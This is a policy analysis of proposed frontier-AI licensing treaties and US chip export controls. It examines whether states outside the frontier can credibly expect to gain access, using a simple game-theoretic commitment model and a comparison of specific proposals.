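# How states shut out of frontier AI development could qualify for it, and why they might believe the offer

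## Why a promise of future access is hard to believe

Frontier AI development means training AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A handful of companies do it, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Several authors want to restrict it by international agreement because they fear that more capable systems could help someone engineer a pandemic, unsettle military deterrence or escape human control, and that the harm would reach countries that had no part in building them. One form of restriction is a licensing regime, under which only approved states, or firms in them, may train systems above a set threshold. Regulators could base the threshold on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

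Leading states, meaning those that already host frontier AI development, would hold licences from the start. Excluded states would forgo such development in return for a promise that they can qualify later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent, because many governments believe the nuclear-weapon states have not fulfilled the disarmament pledge they made in it.

The proposals borrow heavily from the nuclear field. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an international AI agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which participating states regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits broadly and jointly withhold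 essential inputs from states that stay out. Hatz also records the standing objection that a club of advanced states risks dividing the world into tiers, a criticism also made of the nuclear regime.

### Who would be outside

The United States would enter such a regime with most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves some 18% for all other countries. These estimates date from October 2026 and are based on customs records. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the American share of the performance of large chip clusters at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) adds 5% for the European Union. Because the older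 figures measure clusters and the newer ones measure chip deliveries, the lower Chinese figure does not by itself show a decline.

Control of AI computing power is even more concentrated than its location. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A country that hosts one of their data centres gains some leverage, but it does not gain an AI laboratory of its own.

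The count of models looks similar. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI's staff compile the underlying list by hand and include models for their citations or historical interest as well as their performance, so having a model on the list does not make a country a frontier developer. Elsewhere, even public AI supercomputers are scarce. Stanford HAI counts 2 in South Asia, 3 in the Middle East and North Africa, and 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean by 2025, against 85 in China.

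On this evidence, the two leading states are the United States and China. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, name the same two, but note that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing frontier capabilities and could join them. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7%, Stanford HAI reports, although China has about a seventh as much hardware as the United States.

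The frontier also advances while an excluded state waits. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace held for five years, the quarterly total would be about a hundred times its present level. A state that had built nothing in the meantime would be very far behind when it received its licence.

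### Use, means and permission

Leading states might promise an excluded state the use of models that others have built, through an application or a paid connection to the developer's servers. They might promise the chips, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods needed to build models. Or they might promise legal permission to train a system above the line. Dennis and colleagues list development resources, access to systems and part of the financial proceeds as things states could share. They don't list permission, understandably, since it becomes scarce only once a licensing regime exists.

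None of these replaces the others. A state needs a licence to run a cluster legally, but it also needs the chips. A share of the proceeds may do little for states that want a part in developing the technology, as Clare, Manning and Dennis observe in their summary of the longer report. Abecassis and colleagues argue that states outside the frontier must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off. If they abstain, they fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint frontier project of mid-sized powers, but a licensing regime would forbid this until the project's members qualified. Few excluded states could use a licence on their own in any case, since projections in the same memo put the cost of the leading training run of 2028 at $6.6 billion and the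 cluster to run it on at $20.6 billion.

Some of these promises are also easier to take back than others. A provider can cut off use of its models overnight. Chips stay where they are after delivery, though they age, and nobody can take back knowledge once it is shared. A regime can revoke a licence to train models, but the state keeps the models it has already trained. Leading states therefore have reason to hesitate longest over permission to train, and excluded states have reason to expect them to.

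### The commitment problem in numbers

The underlying problem is what economists call time inconsistency, where a plan suits the promiser when it makes the promise but no longer suits it when the time comes to act. In an invented example, an excluded state that signs loses 40 units of value now, through the research it gives up and the inspections it accepts, and the licence it is promised will be worth 100 in present value. If the state puts the chance of delivery at *p*, signing is worth 100*p* − 40, so it signs only if *p* is above 0.4.

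By the time the licence is due, the excluded state has held back for years and the leading state has already had the benefit. Refusing the licence keeps out a rival, which is worth 50 to the leading state, but it also makes other governments trust the leading state less, a loss it values at 20. Refusing leaves it 30 ahead, so it refuses. The excluded state can work this out before it signs, so it sets *p* at zero, values the offer at −40 and stays out. Both lose, because a kept promise would have left the excluded state 60 better off and given the leading state the years of restraint it wanted.

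The excluded state signs if *pV* > *C*, where *C* is its sacrifice, *V* is the value of the licence and *p* is its estimate of the chance that the leading state will deliver. The leading state delivers if its loss from refusing, *R*, is larger than its gain from refusing, *G*. The excluded state doesn't know *G* or *R* exactly, so it has to estimate the chance that *R* > *G*. If it is sure that *G* is 50 but thinks *R* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 80, then *p* is 30/80, or 37.5%, which is slightly too low for it to sign.

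A leading state can reduce what the excluded state gives up by signing. If it offers use of its models during the wait, and the excluded state values that at 15, the sacrifice falls to 25, and a chance just above one in four that the promise will be kept is enough to justify signing. Pressure has the same effect, since a state that will get no chips outside the regime has less to lose by joining. Neither measure changes the 30 that the leading state gains by refusing access. Smuggling also weakens the pressure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power China had.

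AI may well raise *G* and lower *R*. Abecassis and colleagues expect winner-take-most markets, because training is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, and they conclude that countries in control of frontier AI will have few structural incentives to spread it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how the NATO states and China might later relax an agreed cap on training compute. Finke thinks reputation is a great power's main reason to comply when no party can physically halt another's development. Reputation is worth most if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which Finke calls uncertain. A country whose AI systems supply what it used to buy abroad would lose less if other countries stopped trusting it.

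A leading state that refuses access on the promised date may sincerely think the applicant's safeguards are inadequate, and it may be right. Dennis and colleagues point out that wider access can spread dangerous capabilities and intensify the competition that makes development less safe. But outsiders cannot easily tell a sincere refusal from a pretext, so a state that refuses in bad faith faces fewer consequences for breaking its promise.

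The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to the United Nations under which nations would have surrendered all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that it did so because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They treat this as a lesson about fairness, but a government that simply disbelieved the offer would also have rejected it.

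### What each device changes

Treaty drafters have four devices for changing these numbers: objective criteria, sunset and review clauses, independent adjudication, and self-binding by the leading states. The table applies each one separately to the example. Its values are invented, like the original ones, and only the direction of each change applies to real treaties.

| Device | Effect on a refusal | Gain from refusing | Loss from refusing | Net gain |
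|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The leading state simply declines | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| Objective criteria | The breach is plain to see | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Sunset clause | The leading state must win a renewal | 35 | 20 | +15 |
| Review clause | The leading state must refuse on the record | 50 | 25 | +25 |
| Independent adjudication | The leading state must defy a ruling | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Self-binding | The leading state forfeits a stake of 35 | 50 | 55 | −5 |

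A qualification criterion is a published test that an applicant must pass. Once an applicant has passed, refusing it access is harder to excuse with a pretext and does more damage to the refuser's reputation. But good tests are hard to write. Finke wants any condition for relaxing an AI agreement to be accurate, meaning it tracks whether the risk has fallen, and verifiable, meaning nobody can dispute the result, but finds that these aims generally conflict. Firms with money at stake would try to meet the letter of the condition regardless of its purpose, and other interests would try to keep the restriction in place. An objective test can also be out of reach. If it required a fixed share of the world's computing power, an applicant would have to add computing power as fast as everyone else just to keep its share.

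A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless the parties renew it. The leading state can then no longer refuse access by doing nothing. It has to win a renewal or obstruct the newcomer by other means, such as withholding chips, so it gains less from refusing. But if the leading states can renew on their own, the clause gives the excluded state little assurance. Finke values a fixed term for its simplicity and good precedent, but warns that developers who expect it to lapse would spend the last part of the term preparing to surge, and that lobbyists would target the renewal vote. A review clause is weaker, since it obliges the parties to re-examine the terms at a set time without ending them. Finke recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation, set up at the start, specifies the conditions for safe development. That may suit parties of similar standing, but an excluded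 state would have to sign before those conditions existed.

Independent adjudication gives the decision to a body that the interested states do not control. The leading state can then refuse an applicant only by disobeying the ruling, which hurts it more than disappointing the applicant would. Leading states will foresee this when they negotiate, so an adjudicator strong enough to reassure the excluded states may deter the leading ones from joining. Finke expects signatories to disagree with an expert council about which risks matter and how much caution they warrant, to see its authority as a limit on their sovereignty, and so to be less willing to join.

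In self-binding, the leading state restricts its own later choices before asking others to trust it. It can write the promise into domestic law or use escrow, which means placing the promised good with a third party who releases it when stated conditions hold. In the table, a forfeit of 35 is enough to make delivery the better choice. Some proposals that Finke cites go further and would have signatories jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. An excluded state that held such a key could halt the leading state's programme if refused a licence. Finke assumes that no such system will exist when an agreement begins.

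How believable the promise is also depends on the excluded state's own strength. One company has built a frontier data centre in around four months, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Finke, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows twelve. A state that already owns the chips could therefore respond to a refusal by building within about a year, which reduces the 50, while a state without chips could only complain. The promise of permission is thus more believable to states that already have the means to build than to those the regime would shut out most completely.

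The devices support one another. An adjudicator needs published criteria, or it has only its own judgement to apply. If there is no adjudicator, the leading state decides whether the applicant has met the criteria. In the example, criteria, a sunset clause and an adjudicator together raise the leading state's loss from breaking its promise to 50 and lower its gain to 35, so it delivers without any forfeit. Adding the effects together probably overstates them, since other governments may be about as angry at one breach as at three. Drafters also have little precedent to work from. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty ends. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave.

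Applying the calculation to actual regimes means answering five questions. Did the insiders promise use, means or permission? What test did an outsider have to pass to qualify? Who decided whether it had passed? What happened on the due date? And what did a state lose if it broke the promise? The last question is the hardest to answer, because when insiders kept a promise, there is no record of what they would have lost by breaking it.

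## What proposed AI licensing treaties offer states outside the frontier

No licensing treaty for frontier AI exists, so an excluded state can judge the offer only from proposals. Most would give it chips or help it use models that others have built. The only proposal with a full set of treaty articles includes no test that a state could pass to be allowed to train a frontier system, and no end date for the restrictions. The other texts are shorter and looser, and a one-page statement can't fairly be expected to include an appeals procedure, but an excluded state can hold the leading states only to written commitments.

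### Certifying a state's rules

The idea that a state could qualify for frontier AI development goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors. It proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would check whether a country's own oversight of AI meets international standards. That country's regulators would remain responsible for individual firms and projects. The proposal borrows features from existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Member states would enforce the standards by refusing imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised hardware to those jurisdictions.

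An excluded state should prefer this certification scheme to a treaty that names the licence-holders, because a country with good regulators would pass whether or not it had an AI laboratory when the treaty began. But the certificate only lifts a trade ban, and does not itself oblige anyone to sell the country chips. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a leading state could continue its military programme outside it.

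*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, proposes to influence how countries regulate frontier AI mainly by controlling their access to chips. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation, and under a Secure Chips Agreement a country without the certificate could not import advanced chips. The paper's account of domestic regulation suggests what a certifiable system would include. Developers would notify their government before any training run above a threshold, currently 10²⁶ FLOP, and might eventually need its approval. They would also guard their models against theft, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests.

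Belfield expects these duties to become stricter as AI systems improve. He cites a RAND scale of five security levels and notes that no company had yet met the third. He thinks companies may need help from their own state's intelligence agencies to meet the top two. If the certificate ever required either of those, a country with weak agencies would not qualify, however carefully it regulated its developers.

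Belfield leaves entry open because access to chips is his main inducement to join, and states that join must be able to get them. He also gives the agency a duty to promote research, access and benefit-sharing alongside its safeguards. Yet his chip rule, like Trager's, only bans supplying uncertified states and doesn't require anyone to supply certified ones. The ban works because so few companies make the goods. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear suppliers control. A certified state might therefore have only one possible seller. If that seller's government blocked the export, it would break no promise, and its reputation would suffer less than if it had broken one.

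The last institution Belfield suggests is a joint public-private project in which the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs. It would later absorb the remaining projects. If all his institutions came about, a certified state outside the alliance could buy chips, but frontier training would move into a project it did not belong to.

### A cap for everyone, run by two states

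*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete treaty text, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in the United States. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They think developers are not on track to make it safe, and they want a halt that might last decades.

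The halt would bind the leaders as well. No party could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in roughly a week.

The proposed treaty would ban new models above a cap and license development below it. The ban's one real advantage for an excluded state is that the frontier would stay roughly where it was while the state waited. The leaders would keep their head start, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 existing models were already above the cap in mid-2025, and their owners could go on running them. Other parties would have no claim on these models. Article XIII, on testing, gives a party access to a model it did not train only if the owner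 agrees.

The leading states control the licensing system. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, sets policy and makes decisions by consensus. A technical body does the daily work, and either Council member can veto its decisions.

If Brazil joined and one of its universities wanted to train a general-purpose model in Portuguese with 10²³ FLOP, about a week's work for 160 H100s, Article IV would require Brazil to report the run beforehand and open the training code and data to the technical body. The university could use only techniques on an approved list. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The article sets no deadline for their answer and doesn't require them to give reasons.

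If the American inspector refuses, Brazil can raise a concern under Article XI, which the United States must acknowledge within 36 hours and clarify within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, Brazil may ask the Executive Council to adjudicate, but the United States is half of the Council. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say they borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention here. They mention that the convention encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but their own article doesn't include this step.

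The draft's firmest promise is in Article VI, which gives sales of AI chips to parties a presumption of approval and sales to non-parties a presumption of denial. But chipmaking equipment can move between parties only if the Council agrees, after weighing the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last only a few years but a factory can make them for many, so a country could join, build up an industry and then withdraw. Article VIII also restricts research into better chips. The Council may limit the world's annual output of AI chips to replacements and modest growth, with no rule for dividing it among the parties, so a country that joined with few chips might lawfully be left with few.

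Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI could be added to the Council, but the articles contain no test for who qualifies. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, which only the Council can adopt, so the United States and China would each have a veto over a third member. The commentary explains that fewer members make the agreement quicker to adjust, and that Scher and colleagues prefer not to settle membership in advance because it will depend on each state's bargaining strength when negotiations begin. A state with little leverage today therefore has no assurance of a seat.

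Later writers have strengthened the case for a pact between the United States and China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both states. This gives neither of them a reason to admit a third. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, matters more to outsiders because it maintains that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. The methods that let Washington check on Beijing could also let an applicant prove that it meets a standard, if one exists.

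### Lifting the cap, and leaving

Article XV gives the draft unlimited duration, with no sunset clause. Scher and colleagues say they intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The articles set no conditions for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues discuss conditions in the main body of their paper, but call the details open to debate. One possible condition is a strong field of research in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over many years. Others are an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

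All of these conditions describe the state of the world, and none describes anything a single country could do to qualify. A government could regulate its developers faultlessly for twenty years and be no closer to permission than one that had done nothing. The condition about proliferation might even count against new developers. The conditions also fall short of Finke's demand for tests that nobody can dispute, because states with a stake in the answer will disagree about whether a scientific consensus exists.

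Under the agreement's review clause, the Council must invite all parties to a conference every three years to examine how the agreement is working. Parties can also recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. The Council's own amendments take effect as soon as its members reach consensus, so a party outside the Council could be bound by terms it never accepted. Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the limits, but it would be equally effective against a justified request to loosen them.

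Scher and colleagues make leaving the treaty hard because one withdrawal could set off a race. A state must give twelve months' notice. During that time it must either place its chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents under Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, it can still face what Article XII calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

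The barriers also prevent an excluded state from credibly threatening to build its own AI if a promise to it is broken, because under Article XV it would lose its chips if it withdrew. The article also applies to the United States and China, but realistically only China could enforce it against the United States, and only the United States could enforce it against China.

Scher and colleagues also list stronger deterrents to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently shut them down. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips, which would then need regular approval from several parties. The leaders could also place key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. This last option resembles escrow. Scher and colleagues suggest it to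 stop the leaders from leaving, but negotiators could also apply it when a leading state refuses a licence that is due. It is the only measure in the paper that would give an excluded state control of something the leaders would not want to lose.

### Access without a licence

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, written for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He expects most nations to reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping it from others. He points out that many in the Global South think Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised to share peaceful nuclear technology, has under-delivered. He therefore argues that access to AI must be "real, funded, and early".

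Stauffacher models the binding rules on the regulation of large banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system, and kept the rest of banking regulation national. Regulators identify these banks by their size and by judging how connected and how replaceable they are. He would do the same for AI. A system would come under the binding rules if its training took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and its capabilities went well beyond those of earlier systems. The rules would address loss of human control and misuse for biological, cyber or military harm.

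Under such a design, the rules apply to any developer that crosses a threshold, and no state has to apply for admission. A laboratory in Nigeria that crossed it would take on the same duties as OpenAI. Stauffacher argues that this neutrality makes the rules negotiable between rivals. It also removes much of the commitment problem, since the leaders have no promised licence to withhold. However, he does not settle whether developers would need approval before training, and if they did, the question of who grants it would return. He wants the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review the threshold on a fixed schedule. The panel is the closest these proposals come to an independent adjudicator, although it would only move the threshold and would not hear individual cases.

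Under Stauffacher's access commitments, countries would adapt open models to their own languages, laws and health systems, which he thinks yields most of the developmental value at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. Neighbouring countries would pool computing power. Development banks would help pay for open models as public goods; his example is Apertus, a fully open model from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich. He would negotiate these commitments and the risk obligations as a single bargain.

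Outsiders could check such promises fairly easily, because they could see whether a computing centre had received its money and chips. The word "early" has no date attached, so they would have to negotiate one. Early delivery would also mean they give up less by signing. But Stauffacher himself shows why using other people's systems is a weak substitute for owning some. When data centres in the Gulf came under attack in June 2026, banking, payments and transport failed in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

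The statement that leaders issued at the UN that September is vaguer still. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatures from 20 states and the European Commission. News reports counted 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The signatories include Canada and the United Arab Emirates, which both have companies with frontier ambitions. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. Nearly all the signatories are governments that a licensing regime would leave outside the frontier.

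The statement calls on companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. It also calls on UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds, but it does not specify those thresholds. It contains no licence, rule for new entrants or legal obligation. For an excluded state, the most useful passages express a wish to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits and call for countries in all regions to have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Evaluation matters because an applicant must be able to test its own systems to show that they are safe.

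Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, deliberately left the institution's form open. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he would personally like a new UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he did not want the initiative to fail because some governments have reservations about the UN. He hopes that the United States and China will join. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. The next day, President Trump nonetheless rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

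Two days later the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published its answer. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) urges every country to license AI companies itself, both before development and before release, and to bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Trager and co-authors also propose restricting market access, but they would have countries do it collectively, against uncertified countries. Under Aguirre's proposal each government acts on its own, so a state outside the frontier could license foreign companies and gain a say over what they sell to its citizens. That say would matter if its market were large. The state would gain no chips, and no assurance that other countries would accept its licences.

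### Building together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a joint frontier project in which mid-sized economies would build together instead of applying to the leading states one at a time.

Pooling would reduce the cost to each state. Split equally among ten countries, the $20.6 billion cluster projected for 2028 would cost about $2.1 billion each, which several mid-sized economies could afford. But the cost may rise. Belfield thinks a training run ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's will be possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. If the total were $300 billion, each of the ten countries would owe $30 billion.

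A joint project that already owned a working cluster would also have bargaining strength that a single country without chips lacks. Its members would need to act early, though, because a regime might give licences from the start to states that already hosted frontier development, and a project that started a year too late would have to qualify. The prospect of a licensing regime could therefore lead states to race faster, even though the regime is meant to calm the race.

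With a chip agreement like Belfield's in force, at least the project's host country would need a certified system of regulation. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the project could not train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Chinese and American inspectors would have to approve its smaller training runs. But Scher and colleagues also list a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the cap. Countries that had already run a joint project might claim a place in it, though the treaty's articles would not entitle them to one.

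### The proposals side by side

In the table, "none" means the named text contains no such provision. The entries for Trager and co-authors and for Belfield come from their abstracts.

| Proposal | Test for an outsider | Who applies it | Time limit | Appeal | Expiry or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and co-authors | National oversight meets international standards | International AI Organization | None in abstract | None in abstract | None in abstract |
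| Belfield | Certified regulation of frontier AI, as a condition for importing chips | International AI Agency | None in abstract | None in abstract | None in abstract |
| Scher and colleagues | Joining, for chips; none for a Council seat or for frontier training | Executive Council (United States and China) and its technical body | None for approvals; five days to answer a complaint | To the same Council | Unlimited; review conference every three years |
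| Stauffacher | None; duties follow from crossing a threshold | UN scientific panel reviews the threshold | "Early", with no date | None | Regular review of the threshold; no end date |
| September 2026 statement | None | An institution that states would "explore" | None | None | None |
| Aguirre | Companies guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable | Each country for itself | None | None | None |

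The two certification schemes come closest to offering objective criteria, but their abstracts include no right to the chips for certified states. Scher and colleagues' proposal binds the leading states most tightly, through the common cap and inspections on each other's soil, but lets those states decide every question about entry. Stauffacher's bargain offers poor countries the most in the near term.

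The drafters had sensible reasons for leaving entry vague. A precise criterion would rule some states out before negotiations began, and Stubb had to leave the institution's form unspecified to get twenty governments to sign. But vagueness helps to win signatures from states that will later need precise terms. States outside the frontier have most influence, especially over chips, data-centre sites and inspections, while the leaders still want them to join. Under a treaty like Scher and colleagues', that influence would shrink on the day the treaty took effect, because the Council could then amend the terms without them.

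## How the United States has granted and withdrawn AI access since 2025

The United States already rations access to AI through its export-control law, without a treaty. Sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department to ship certain goods and technologies abroad, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which items, destinations and buyers require one. The bureau also claims authority over chips made in other countries, on the grounds that most advanced chips are made with American software or equipment. This is the closest thing to a tiered AI regime so far, but it is one state's domestic law. Excluded states did not agree to it and have no right to enforce it.

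### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then eased the requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries, which are listed in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could keep buying almost without restriction. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically nothing. All other countries were given quotas. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that this put India,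 Israel and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen.

Poland was in the quota group too, although it belongs to NATO. A Polish university could have ordered up to about 1,700 advanced graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models) without a licence, and they would not have counted against the national quota. Larger orders would have needed a licence. The bureau would have presumed approval until Poland's purchases for 2025 to 2027 reached the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, and refusal after that.

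The Polish government could have doubled the country's quota to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with Washington. The White House (2025) said such arrangements would align a partner's export controls, clean-energy efforts and technology security with those of the United States. A Polish data-centre company could have applied for National Verified End User status, a form of advance approval, and bought up to 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, more than six times the 50,000 chips the government could have added by signing. Operators from the 18 allies could seek a universal version of the status and then place up to 7% of their worldwide AI capacity in Poland. Chips bought under either status did not count against the quota.

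Gibson Dunn counts over two pages of criteria for companies in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The criteria covered ownership, physical security, supply chains, staff and acceptable use, and were backed by audits and reports. A company that met them still had to persuade the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. According to CSIS, the rule "strongly encouraged" applicants to obtain a government-to-government assurance first, and officials would look closely at applicants' efforts to cut ties with Chinese suppliers.

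There was no comparable test for joining the 18. The bureau said it chose those governments because they had measures against the diversion of technology and an environment in which firms would use AI for common security interests. CSIS had to infer the standard from which countries were left out, and concluded that loyalty was not enough and that Washington also wanted export controls mirroring its own. Having to guess the standard makes it hard for other governments to prepare for it.

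The quota also fell further behind the newest hardware each year because it allowed a fixed amount of computing power. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s had the same total performance as about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, 13,200 of its GB300s, or 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027. Each 2027 chip would therefore be nearly eight times as powerful as an H100. CSIS assumes that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, so doubling the quota by agreement made up for less than two years of progress.

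None of this would have led to frontier development. Gibson Dunn reports that the bureau set the limits for approved national operators about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. The Diplomat (2025) complained of a "two-tiered world order" in which a few countries dominated the rest. CSIS, more sympathetic to the aim, argued that forbidding a country to try to win is different from telling it that it was never going to.

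Besides chips, the rule controlled the weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The bureau claimed jurisdiction over any such model trained on controlled chips, so a laboratory in Warsaw that had built one would have needed American permission to send it to Prague. Companies from the 18 allies could store their weights in secure facilities in quota countries, but other exports of closed weights to those countries faced a presumption of refusal. Models with published weights were exempt.

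Some countries still stood to gain. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, and CSIS thought the United Arab Emirates would welcome the clarity.

### Withdrawn two days before it applied

American export-control law directs the bureau to make its rules "transparent, predictable, and timely" and to keep the flexibility to adapt them. The bureau cited transparency and predictability when it gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply.

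On 13 May the bureau, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes the decision as unsurprising. The replacement and the formal repeal took another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts of the old rule still applied.

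The rescission helped most countries in the middle group by removing their ceiling. It hurt governments and companies that had begun preparing to use the permitted ways of exceeding it. The White House had promised that universal operator status would last on a "global and enduring basis". In November 2026 the bureau abolished the whole programme for approved data-centre operators, including the original version from October 2024.

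This broken promise differs somewhat from the time inconsistency described earlier, in which a leading state makes an offer and later finds it inconvenient, because here a new government disowned an offer it had never made. It could blame its predecessor, so breaking the promise probably did little harm to its reputation. When one administration writes a rule without the legislature, the next can drop it the same way. The offer was also short-term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented the quotas as a three-year roadmap and declined to set any for later years, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the industry.

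### Deals with individual countries

The new administration announced a strategy of sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and began setting terms country by country instead of using a worldwide scale.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) improved China's terms by replacing the presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume of a product that it ships to US customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. That ceiling rises with US sales, whereas the Diffusion Rule's quota for friendly countries was fixed. An excluded state could reasonably conclude that bargaining strength had mattered more than good behaviour.

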